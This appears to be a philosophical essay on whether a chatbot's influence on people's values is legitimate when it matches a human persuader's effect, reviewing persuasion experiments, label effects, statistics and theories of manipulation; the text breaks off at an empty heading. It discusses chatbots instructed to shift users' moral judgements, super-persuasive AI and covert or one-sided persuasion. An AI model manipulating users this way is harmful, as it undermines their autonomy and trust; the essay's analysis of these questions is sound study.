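# Source-Matched Comparisons of AI and Human Persuaders as a Test of Legitimate Influence

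## What a source-matched comparison is

A source-matched comparison is a study that holds as much as possible constant between an AI and a human persuader, so that researchers can attribute any remaining difference in results to the source. The AI is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can hold a conversation or argue a case. These studies measure persuasion, but they also bear on the moral question of whether an AI's influence on what people value was legitimate, meaning that it leaves those people no valid complaint about how their view changed.

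In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to lower the rating if it had started above the midpoint and raise it if it had started below. They discussed four others with a neutral chatbot that avoided the moral issue. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among the 47 people who returned two weeks later fell from 7.48 before the chat to 6.98 immediately after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings did not change significantly after the neutral chats.

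Teng and colleagues had no human persuader in their experiment, so their data can't confirm that a good human advocate would have done the same. That is still a reasonable reply to a reader who finds the result alarming. A persuasive friend with a case for the manager might also have brought people down by half a point, and most of us wouldn't think the friend had wronged anybody. The data also can't support the suggestion by Teng and colleagues that AI persuasion may last longer than human persuasion. For that they rely on earlier research in which the effects of social conformity faded within about three days, but conforming to a group is different from hearing someone argue.

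Under the proposed test, a change in people's values that an AI causes is legitimate if a comparable human persuader would have legitimately changed them in the same way. It is disputed whether a match could establish legitimacy. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna starts from evidence that AI is roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts but still worries, chiefly that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the arguments in circulation. The test also requires choosing a comparison, and Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the size and even the direction of a chatbot's effect depend on what it is compared with.

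### Beliefs, attitudes and values

The test concerns values, but most of the experiments measure something else. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates mental states that describe how the world is from those that concern how it ought to be. A factual belief, such as the belief that a secret plot caused a pandemic, is descriptive. A value is what a person holds to be good, right or important. A policy attitude usually mixes the two. Someone who comes to support importing prescription drugs may have learned that prices would fall, while caring about cheap medicine as much as before, or may have come to care more about it. Their score on a support scale rises in either case.

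Experimenters have mostly measured beliefs and policy attitudes. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, measured confidence in conspiracy theories and other claims that experts reject. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured support for policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes.

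Moral judgements are closer to values than other outcomes are, but a judgement about a single case is still not a value. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked people what to do when someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. A participant might move towards selling online after reading that the uncle will probably understand, without changing how much they think promises matter. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to measure more general dispositions. They used answers to 20 dilemmas to estimate separately how inclined people were to follow moral rules and to maximize overall well-being, and they also measured views on social policies. But their participants talked only to chatbots, so anyone who wants to apply the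 test to values has to rely on matched comparisons on other outcomes and assume that values respond to the source in a similar way.

### Three designs

In a **label-swap experiment**, everyone gets the same content, and only the stated author differs. Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some readers that an expert AI model had generated it, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Because the words are identical, any difference between the groups must come from what readers think of the author. The design doesn't test whether a human would have written the same words.

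The match is looser when the content is a live conversation. Boissin and colleagues introduced the same chatbot to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert". They fixed the model and its instructions, but each exchange also depended on what the participant typed, and people who thought they were writing to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary. Participants also have to believe the label. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Boissin and colleagues infer that a human expert who presented the same facts in the same calm way would do equally well, though they doubt that most humans could, and they acknowledge that their design can't test this.

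A **source-hidden contest** addresses that doubt by using real human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world-champion debaters. The issue, chat platform and attitude questions were the same for both kinds of persuader, and random assignment made the audiences similar on average. The persuaders chose what to say, how much to say and how fast to reply, so the conversations were very unequal. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, compared with 54 words and about 95 seconds for the elite debaters.

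People can still guess at a hidden source, and a 300-word reply that appears instantly is a fairly strong hint that it came from an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought their partner was human, because most had several conversations and the question might have influenced the later ones. Participants in a source-hidden contest can therefore hold different beliefs about the source even though they are all told the same thing about it.

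The remaining design is an **AI held to human limits**. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of their contest in which the AI had to write messages of roughly the debaters' length, at roughly their pace. This matches the two sides on length and speed as well, while leaving knowledge and choice of argument free. The closer match helps explain where an advantage comes from. But people normally use chatbots without these limits, so a tie with humans here doesn't show that the unrestricted version would also tie.

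### The label effect and the persuader effect

The designs estimate different quantities, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let S(source, label) be the mean shift in the direction the persuader wants, for content from a given source under a given label. Then:

- label effect: L = S(AI, "AI") − S(AI, "human")
- persuader effect: P = S(AI, "human") − S(human, "human")

L compares the same content under different labels, while P compares different persuaders under the same label. That label needn't be "human"; in a source-hidden contest, neither side has a label. The numbers below are invented, in points on a 0–100 scale.

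| | AI content, "AI" label | AI content, "human" label | Human content, "human" label | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 12 | 12 | 5 | 0 | +7 |
| Town B | 4 | 12 | 12 | −8 | 0 |
| Town C | 8 | 12 | 8 | −4 | +4 |

In Town A, nobody cares who wrote the message, but the AI moves people more than twice as far as the human does. Someone who ran only a label-swap experiment there would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that AI and human persuasion are equally effective. In Town B, the AI and the human are equally persuasive, but people discount any message with an AI label.

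Town C is the awkward one. If everybody is honest about who they are, the comparison is between AI content under an AI label and human content under a human label. Both move people by 8 points. The match is real, but it comes from a more powerful persuader and a label that happens to offset the extra power. In general the honest comparison is the sum of the two effects:

S(AI, "AI") − S(human, "human") = L + P

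Researchers can measure the pieces separately by varying both the actual author and the stated author in one experiment. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes such a study of relationship advice, which varied the actual author and whether readers saw a human or an AI label. Testing every combination of author and label can also show whether P changes with the label. The table assumes it doesn't, because it has only one column of human content.

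Neither effect is always zero. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) ran the same chatbot under both labels in conversations about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. It reduced belief by 5.88 points more when people thought they were talking to a human, so L was −5.88. Hackenburg and colleagues put the AI's advantage over elite debaters, an estimate of P, at 4.6 points.

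### Reading the numbers

Most of these studies ask people to rate their agreement, or their confidence in a belief, on a scale of 0 to 100 points before and after the persuasion. They usually report the average change, which doesn't show how much each person moved. An average shift of 10 points could come from everyone moving by 10, or from one person in ten moving by 100 while the rest stayed put. An AI and a human with equal averages may therefore have persuaded quite different people.

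Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the argument, so researchers need a control group. In the study by Ballot and colleagues, confidence fell by 7.06 points among people who debated with a chatbot labelled as AI and rose by 0.82 in the control group. The estimated effect is the difference, 7.88 points. Hackenburg and colleagues used an active control, in which people chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Subtracting the change in that group removes the effect of merely having a conversation and answering the questions twice. The control cancels out of L and P, since each is a difference between two persuaded groups, but it still matters for interpreting them because it shows whether either persuader had an effect. If neither did, researchers learn little from finding that the two match.

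A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from a sample is. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval around the AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters runs from 3.1 to 6.1. It excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

The matching argument most easily goes wrong when an interval includes zero, because people often report this as "no difference" when the study may only have been too small to find one. For example, a small study might find a label effect of −1 point with an interval from −11 to +9. That result is not significant, but it is compatible with a label that removes most of a 12-point persuasive effect.

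The real studies are much better than that, but they don't eliminate the problem. Gallegos and colleagues estimated that the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.04 points relative to the human label, with an interval from −2.89 to +0.80. Their messages moved people by 9.74 points on average, so the data are consistent with a penalty of nearly a third of that effect. The researchers describe the persuasive effects as nearly equivalent but acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a small difference.

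In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that a meaningful difference exists. Researchers first state the largest difference they would regard as negligible, then run two one-sided tests to reject differences at least that large, one in each direction. If both tests reject, they have evidence that the true difference lies within those bounds. With each test at the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval fits entirely within the bounds.

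Hackenburg and colleagues did not report such a test for their best-known tie. The AI that was restricted to human limits and the debaters who had received extra coaching differed by 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6. That interval is narrow enough that a reader who regards two points as trivial can fairly take it as evidence of a close match. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had committed, before seeing the data, to the largest difference they would count as trivial.

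In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot and fixed the equivalence bounds in advance at 3.7 points either way. The difference between people who saw a prominent AI label and people who saw no label was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to +2.08, so the equivalence test passed. But 98–99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, said they had been talking to an AI. The experiment therefore shows that the label made little difference to people who already recognized the AI. It doesn't estimate L, because hardly anyone in it believed the chatbot was human.

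## Whether matching a human's effect can make influence legitimate

The parity argument takes someone from an experimental match to a moral verdict. It has three premises:

1. A comparable human persuader would have caused the same shift.
2. That human's influence would have been legitimate.
3. Nothing morally relevant differs between the human's influence and the AI's.

Therefore the AI's influence is legitimate.

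The argument is valid, but premises 2 and 3 are enough for the conclusion without premise 1. If two influences are alike in every way that matters morally, and one is legitimate, so is the other. Premise 1 rules out only a difference in effect. It is also the only premise that persuasion experiments test at all directly, so someone who cites only a tie between an AI and a human has not supported premises 2 and 3.

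"The same shift" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the human would have left the person with the same view, or that the human would have brought them to it by the same means, using the same considerations and being just as open about the purpose. The second reading makes premise 3 much more plausible because it already assumes much of it. Most experiments support only the first reading.

### The charge of prejudice

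Suppose a reader finds a message about drug prices fair and convincing, then learns that a language model wrote it and calls it manipulation. The words, the evidence and the reasoning that led her to agree have not changed. If she would have accepted the same message from an economist, she seems to be objecting only to the author. We normally regard such an objection as prejudice when the author is a person.

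McKenna offers good support for this side. In one of his examples, a chatbot gives a user sound arguments for lowering taxes, and the user thinks them over and becomes less confident that the rich should pay more. McKenna sees nothing irrational in this, because rationality depends on how well people respond to evidence and reasons, not on where they got them. He accepts that sources matter when an argument rests on data the listener can't check. But humans also lie and make mistakes, and he finds no general reason to trust AI-generated content less. Thinking everything through alone isn't a realistic alternative for most people on most issues. Where it is possible, McKenna suspects that it helps people understand the issue better but doesn't necessarily make their beliefs more rational.

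The charge of prejudice defeats the claim that influence is illegitimate merely because an AI produced it, but it doesn't establish premise 3. A critic can accept all of McKenna's point about rationality and still object to the persuader's purpose or omissions, because a listener can reason well even when the persuader behaves badly. For example, a juror may respond impeccably to the evidence presented in court while the prosecutor hides the rest.

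Label-swap experiments seem to offer the cleanest support for parity, but researchers have to mislead some participants about who wrote the text or who they are talking to. Those participants may have grounds to object to the lie even if it made no difference to their score.

### What a match passes on

McKenna mentions a 2024 study by Goldstein and colleagues, who found that propaganda written by GPT-3, an early large language model, was nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. This similarity doesn't justify GPT-3's propaganda, because matching a human's influence makes an AI's influence only as legitimate as the human's. Even a perfect match with a propagandist would show only that both influences are illegitimate. If it is unclear whether the human's influence is legitimate, the match leaves the AI's legitimacy unclear too.

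It is often unclear whether matching a human's effect can make influence legitimate. The champion debaters who competed against the AI in the contest by Hackenburg and colleagues are experts at arguing whichever side they have to defend. An audience in a debating hall knows this and can allow for it, but somebody chatting by text with a stranger may not. The debaters' skill makes them a demanding benchmark for how much a persuader can achieve, but not for how a persuader ought to behave.

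A defender of parity might reply that some human would have changed the person's mind anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. A doctor has to describe an operation in terms of either survival or death, so some framing is unavoidable, and defenders infer that deliberately choosing the more effective frame isn't manipulative. The entry responds with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train to a job interview and uses the crush to shove a rival candidate out of the door. Passengers were bound to bump into each other by accident, but that doesn't excuse Jones for shoving someone on purpose.

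The analogy isn't exact, because the ordinary jostling wouldn't have put the rival on the platform, whereas premise 1 grants that the human would have produced the same result. But the defence still fails, because a pickpocket can't excuse a theft by pointing out that another pickpocket was waiting at the next stop.

What would otherwise have happened can still matter when assessing how well people reasoned, rather than what they concluded. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* compares two people who consent to something after someone has influenced them. Betty would have been subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, regardless of what anyone did. The influence didn't make her deliberation worse, and she consented for health reasons that she correctly appreciated. Alan's decision was affected by biases that would have played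 no part without the other person's interference. Applying this comparison to AI would require evidence that the chatbot left people reasoning no worse than the human would have, which a change on a 0–100 scale doesn't provide.

### When the AI moves people further

McKenna doubted that AI would ever be significantly more persuasive than people, since humans are fairly good at noticing when someone is untrustworthy. The AI's lead over elite debaters has made that doubt out of date. Premise 1 is therefore sometimes false because the AI is more persuasive than humans, which is the possibility that worries people most. A critic may then reverse the argument and claim that the influence must be illegitimate because no human could have moved people this far.

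If premise 1 fails, the parity argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. A well-informed doctor changes more minds than a badly informed one, and we don't object to that. An AI that can find the relevant study and answer a person's actual objection within a second may persuade more because it gives people more relevant information.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* considers systems that are far more persuasive than humans but not reliably truthful. It mainly argues that such systems would give us an undercutting defeater for beliefs we form through argument, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, someone who thinks a wall is red gets an undercutting defeater when they learn that a red lamp is shining on it. If a system can make almost anything sound convincing, finding its case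 convincing gives us little reason to believe the conclusion.

A small calculation separates this worry from the size of the effect. Suppose a listener starts out 50% confident in a claim. Let *a* be the chance that a persuader convinces them if the claim is true, and *b* the chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, their confidence after being convinced should be *a* / (*a* + *b*).

| Persuader | *a* (claim true) | *b* (claim false) | Justified confidence |
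|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Indiscriminate AI | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Discriminating AI | 0.95 | 0.20 | 83% |

Both AIs are much more convincing than the human when the claim is true, but the discriminating one is a better guide to whether it is true than the human, while the indiscriminate one is nearly useless for this. The important measure is how much a persuader's success depends on the claim being true, and researchers can estimate that only where they know the right answer. People dispute whether questions about values have right answers, so the calculation may apply only to the factual claims made in arguing about them.

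Speed raises a similar issue. A fast reply does no harm if the listener can stop and think about it. But if it contains more claims than anyone would bother to check, the extra persuasion may come from the listener giving up on checking. The measured persuasive effect could be the same in both cases.

### Whether equal outcomes can rule out manipulation

A persuader who uses no force can still wrong people by manipulating them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines harmful manipulation by its process, as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. If manipulation is defined by its process, two persuaders can have equal effects while only one of them manipulates. But philosophers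 disagree about which features of the process count, and therefore about what a comparison of AI and human persuaders would have to match.

The simplest version of the view that manipulation bypasses reason covers influences that involve no deliberation, such as subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, but very little of what we ordinarily call manipulation is like that. A more useful version concerns covert influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. Two surgeons might get the same share of patients to agree to an operation, one by explaining the risks and the other by quietly choosing the most reassuring way to state them. We could not tell from their equal success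 which surgeon's influence was covert.

Covertness can't fully explain what makes influence manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because people usually notice when someone is nagging or guilt-tripping them. Some philosophers therefore focus on hidden intentions, which experimenters can study by telling people what a persuader is trying to achieve. But hidden intentions don't explain every case either, since a teenager who nags for a new phone has an obvious aim.

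Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad. An appeal to the Golden Rule works partly by getting people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and it would be odd to call that manipulative. Hardly anyone argues about right and wrong without some appeal to feeling. If such appeals were always manipulative, most human moral advocates would be manipulators, and matching their effect would not help show that an AI's influence is legitimate.

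Moti Gorin proposes, more promisingly, that manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. This applies to the moral-values experiment by Teng and colleagues, where the chatbot took a side based on the participant's starting score, not the merits of the case. A human who chose sides by the same rule would be open to the same objection, so on Gorin's account a perfect match between the chatbot's effect and that human's might well confirm the problem. One could answer that each argument may still have been good. The account is hard to apply until we know whether the reasons that matter are the ones the listener hears or the ones that determine what the persuader says.

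On a trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, as Iago does to Othello. Suppose two people each become 10 points more favourable to importing medicines, one after reading an accurate price comparison and the other after reading a fabricated one. A trickery account distinguishes these cases, but both show the same change on the attitude scale. Fact-checking the persuaders' claims helps tell them apart, though it won't catch misplaced guilt or fear.

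Philosophers also disagree about whose standard of fault applies. Claudia Mills and Robert Noggle have defended accounts on which a manipulator offers what the manipulator takes to be a bad reason, while Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. The difference hardly matters for Iago, who knows that the reasons he offers are bad, but it matters a lot for a chatbot if, as many philosophers think, it has no opinion about which reasons are bad.

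A third group of philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of pressure that falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best but takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. A chatbot might get the same agreement with less pressure, since refusing it usually has no social consequences. Equal outcomes would then understate the case for the AI. But a chatbot could apply more pressure than a human if it keeps raising the subject, or if the person depends on it for company.

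Some philosophers doubt that any single definition covers all this. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is better to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and consider whether influence of that sort is a problem. That seems a sensible way to test premise 3, since a researcher can check whether both persuaders told the truth and were open about their aims without first defining manipulation.

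### How the person came to hold the value

Some accounts of autonomy emphasize how a person acquired a value. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes two academics. Ann works extremely hard because, over the years, she has come to care about philosophy more than almost anything else. Beth is just as gifted but has a more relaxed life, until her dean hires brainwashers to implant Ann's values in her. The two women now care about the same things to the same degree. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control what she cares about and left her unable to shed the values they implanted.

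The outcomes match perfectly. Both women would give identical answers to a survey after the brainwashing, but only Beth has been wronged. If Mele is right, her case shows that no comparison of where people end up can establish that a change was legitimate. It doesn't show that chatbots undermine autonomy, since an ordinary conversation is very unlike brainwashing.

John Christman offers a test that applies more readily to conversations. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he proposes that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they attended to how it was developing and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted had they attended. The reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may inhibit the person's capacity to reflect. In later work, he asks whether the person would feel alienated from the value after reflecting on its history.

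A participant in the Teng experiment might start at 8 on the scale, come down to 6, and then learn that the chatbot argued for leniency only because she had started high. She might disown the change, or she might decide that the arguments were good and that she doesn't care why she heard them. On Christman's view, her answer counts, provided she reflects properly, and another participant could reasonably answer differently. A match between the average effects of an AI and a human can't settle whether the influence was legitimate for either participant. Researchers could get closer by telling participants everything about the persuader afterwards and asking whether they stand by their new view.

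Franklin and colleagues use the term *preference-change preference* for a preference about how one's preferences form, as distinct from a *meta-preference*, which is about which preferences to have. For example, someone might be glad to become more forgiving but not want an advertisement to cause the change. They draw on Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal methods interfere with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. On this account, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but induced addiction isn't.

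Franklin and colleagues distinguish "permissible" preference change from manipulation but don't define "permissible". They come closest when they favour methods that aren't manipulative, are used with the person's best interest in mind and help the person towards their goals. The last criterion fits value shifts badly because the goals may themselves change. Taken strictly, it would also count against a teacher who gives a student a new ambition.

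Relying on people's endorsement is also difficult because a persuader who changes someone's values may change the standards by which they judge the persuasion. People brought up in a closed sect, for example, often approve of their upbringing. Asking people in advance which influences they would accept avoids this problem, but may give a lot of weight to an ill-considered dislike of machines. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Something similar seems right for preferences about the source of influence, though that leaves open how strong or well informed those preferences have to be.

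### The same reasoning in the free-will debate

Philosophers have argued for decades over a premise very like premise 3. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes a man, Plum, who commits a murder after reasoning selfishly. In the first case, neuroscientists control his brain states from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life, and in the third, strict training in his home and community made him selfish. In the last, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events determine everything he does. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no case differs relevantly from the next, so he isn't responsible in the last one either. Mele's zygote argument has a similar structure. A goddess designs a zygote so that the person who grows from it will perform a particular act thirty years later, and the question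 is how he differs from anyone else in a deterministic world.

The replies fall into two groups, which the philosopher Michael McKenna (not the Robin McKenna who wrote about persuasive AI) named in 2008. A *soft-line* reply identifies a relevant difference between the manipulated person and the ordinary one, perhaps in how they acquired their values. A *hard-line* reply accepts that there is no relevant difference but holds that the manipulated person is still responsible. Michael McKenna favours the hard line against Pereboom. He argues that if Plum meets all the ordinary conditions for responsibility, we should be less sure of our first reaction to the case with the neuroscientists.

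A soft-line critic of the parity argument rejects premise 3 and names a relevant difference, such as a hidden sponsor. A hard-line critic accepts premise 3 and rejects premise 2. If a few minutes with a chatbot can soften someone's view of favouritism, and this is no different from what a charming colleague does, perhaps we should think worse of the colleague. The lack of a relevant difference means only that we should judge the two cases alike. Which of our existing judgements we should give up depends on which we hold with better reason.

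The comparison has limits. The free-will cases usually involve what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls global manipulation, the radical reprogramming of most of someone's mind, and few philosophers have explored how it relates to everyday manipulation. Pereboom also asks whether Plum is responsible for what he did, whereas legitimate influence concerns whether a person has a complaint about what somebody did to them. Othello, for example, can be guilty of murder even though Iago wronged him.

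Some of Pereboom's critics thought Plum's case was special because other people had plans for him. Pereboom replaced the neuroscientists with a machine that had come into existence by chance, and argued that Plum would still not be responsible. If he is right, a person's control over their own mind can suffer without anyone intending it to.

### When rational persuasion is wrong

A defender of parity could concede most of this and restrict the argument to *rational* persuasion. If both persuaders only give reasons, and people change their minds because of those reasons, there may seem to be nothing left to object to.

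Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, argue that rational persuasion can be wrong. They consider it sufficient for rational persuasion that the persuader gets someone to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons for it, that the person adopts it because they recognize some of those reasons, and that the persuader intends all of this. The reasons must be facts that really do count in favour of the attitude. Mitchell and Douglas describe cases that meet these conditions but share features with coercion or manipulation that plausibly make those wrong, such as disrespect, harm, interference with autonomy or inducing a mistake. They claim only that such persuasion is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, which other considerations may outweigh.

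In one case, Daphne wants Charles to believe that a shop is open when she knows it is closed. She tells him, truthfully, that it is normally open at this hour and that none of the regular customers he has met today mentioned a closure. Each fact is a genuine reason to believe the shop is open, but the belief is false. In another case, taken from Mills, a politician talks to conservative voters about jobs and to a gay and lesbian group about gay rights, without mentioning to either audience the policies that would lose its votes. Each group hears real reasons, but the politician chose them for their effect rather than their relevance.

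Their case about Bertha bears most directly on the charge of prejudice. Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and hasn't decided whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, gives her excellent reasons for one option without being asked. A close friend might have been entitled to say the same words, but Alice lacks the *standing* to intervene because she hardly knows Bertha and Bertha hasn't yet had time to think. Objecting to Alice isn't prejudice, even though the objection depends partly on who she is. So a persuader's identity can be relevant even when the arguments are good.

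The implications for AI are less clear. A chatbot has no friendship with its user that would entitle it to volunteer views on an abortion, and a company that made it do so might be in a worse position than Alice. But people often ask chatbots for advice, and asking removes much of the objection. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for the best case against their own view has little reason to object that it lacked standing to give one.

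Not everyone accepts that good arguments can be disrespectful. *Paternalistic persuasion* defends the common view that merely offering arguments and appealing to someone's reasoning isn't paternalistic. It argues against George Tsai, who thinks it can be when the persuader acts out of distrust and gets in the way of the other person's own thinking. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026), a doctoral thesis, adds that people have a prima facie duty not to let distrust in others' capacity to engage with moral reasons make them give up on persuading them. If so, keeping quiet can also be disrespectful. I think Bertha's case survives these objections only if the problem is Alice's timing and her relationship to Bertha, and not simply that Alice argued.

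Leaving out facts raises a related problem. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion. She believes her conclusion and gives him sound arguments for it, but deliberately omits some true facts about fetal development because she expects them to mislead him. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and argues that it wrongs Bob, who presumably wanted to decide on all the evidence he would regard as relevant and never agreed to let Anna choose it for him.

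The objection to leaving out the other side applies only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. We expect salespeople and politicians to give one side, and can look for the other side ourselves. A campaigner and a chatbot could therefore send the same one-sided message, with the same effect, and only the chatbot's would be wrongful, because its users took it for a neutral assistant. Telling users that the chatbot is arguing for one side would remove this particular objection.

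Breakey also allows that a persuader with little time may reasonably stick to the most important points, though this excuse weakens as a discussion gets longer. It is weaker still for an AI that can write 300 words almost instantly, because the speed that helps it persuade people also makes it easier to include opposing evidence.

### Persuaders without intentions

Many philosophers think that AI systems have no intentions, and on some accounts manipulation requires them. If both are right, a chatbot that repeated Iago's lines to Othello word for word wouldn't be manipulating him. That would be a morally relevant difference in the AI's favour, but it would hardly reassure the person being influenced.

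One response is to require less intent for manipulation. Marcia Baron argues that trying to get someone to do what one wants, while being reckless about the means, is enough. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, whose extravagant gifts make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Michael Klenk goes further and counts influence as manipulative when the method is chosen without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the target. An algorithm that tries different notifications and keeps the ones that hold people's attention seems to fit that description, but a system designed to check that its arguments are sound might not.

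Dropping the mental requirement altogether risks counting too much influence as manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a person who triggers in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive a former relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but the person hasn't manipulated him. An account without intentions has to exclude this case while still including the algorithm. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk treats *manipulated* behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice. Technology can enable an injustice, so it can leave people manipulated even if the machine has nothing resembling a motive. This fits the idea of legitimate influence fairly well, since legitimacy also concerns what the affected person can complain about.

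McKenna avoids the question by treating AI as a persuasive technology. On his view, the *purveyor*, the person or company using the system to persuade, has the intentions and does the persuading. This changes the comparison that the parity argument needs, because the human counterpart of a chatbot's operator may be someone who hires a team of debaters rather than one of the debaters. McKenna acknowledges a complication when the purveyor doesn't know which attitude the system is promoting or what reasons it gives. He suggests it may be enough for the purveyor to intend that people adopt some attitude for some of the reasons provided.

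Accountability also depends on who does the persuading. If a friend talks someone into a bad decision, they can ask her to explain herself, and she risks losing their trust. McKenna considers the objection that an AI has no such "skin in the game", and compares the AI to a sophist who will argue for any conclusion on request. He isn't sure that having a stake is always good, because people often deceive others to serve their own interests. Much of the difference between the friend and the AI disappears if an operator can answer for what a chatbot told people, but if every company involved can blame another, the person has nobody to take a complaint to.

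A persuader can be legitimate without being accountable. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* still changes people's values, and nobody can hold Mill to account for it, but readers can examine his arguments for themselves. Accountability matters more when people have to take a persuader's word for something, such as a statistic they can't check. Two messages can be equally persuasive but depend on trust to different degrees, and the lack of anyone to answer for the AI's claims counts against it mainly when people have to take those claims on trust. McKenna's larger worry about domination by a few purveyors would remain even if every conversation were unobjectionable.

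## Which human alternative to compare against

The parity argument's first premise, that a comparable human would have caused the same shift, contains an unspoken "if". A contest between an AI and champion debaters measures what happens if a skilled human sits down with someone and argues. It doesn't measure how likely that conversation was to take place. People who appeal to a match tend to run four questions together:

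- Could some human have caused this shift?
- Would a human in fact have caused it in this person?
- What do people like this typically meet instead of the AI?
- What would have happened with no influence at all?

A retired bus driver might turn against factory farming after a week of talking to a chatbot. A gifted campaigner could perhaps have persuaded him too, but none would have called, and his friends would have changed the subject. People in his position mostly see advertisements for cheap chicken, which influence them in the opposite direction. Without any influence, he would probably have continued to give factory farming no thought.

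### Could and would

Almost any influence passes a test that requires only that some human *could* have had the same effect. Some teachers, preachers and cult leaders have changed nearly everything their followers cared about, so a defender of parity can usually find a possible human to match the AI. Restricting the test to "comparable" humans helps, but the result then depends heavily on who counts as comparable. A chatbot could be compared to a stranger who has ten minutes to influence someone, or to a friend who has ten years.

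Asking whether a human *would* have caused the shift makes the test too strict. A teenager in a town with no philosophy teacher might come to care about animals after asking a chatbot for the arguments on each side. She has no grounds for complaint just because nobody else would have shown her those arguments. The question is still useful to anyone worried about the AI's effects on a whole society, because the answer shows how much the AI changed what people value.

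The two questions can have very different answers. In this invented example, a campaign's chatbot moves people by 12 points, and a skilled human could have done the same. Without the chatbot, 5% of these people would have had a conversation with a canvasser worth 8 points, 45% would have seen an advertisement worth 1 point, and 50% would have met nothing. The expected human shift is:

0.05 × 8 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.85 points

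| Human alternative | Human shift | What the AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled human argues with everyone | 12 | 0 |
| A canvasser calls (5% of people) | 8 | 4 |
| An advertisement appears (45% of people) | 1 | 11 |
| The mix people would really have met | 0.85 | 11.15 |
| No influence | 0 | 12 |

So a human could have produced the whole 12-point shift, but about 93% of it is change that no human would have caused. The measured effects of skilled persuaders belong in the top row, but they don't measure how often people encounter such persuaders. The mix may also contain opposing messages. If the advertisements opposed the chatbot's position and moved people by −1, the expected human shift would be −0.05, and the chatbot would have replaced a very slight push in the opposite direction.

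### When the alternative changes the sign

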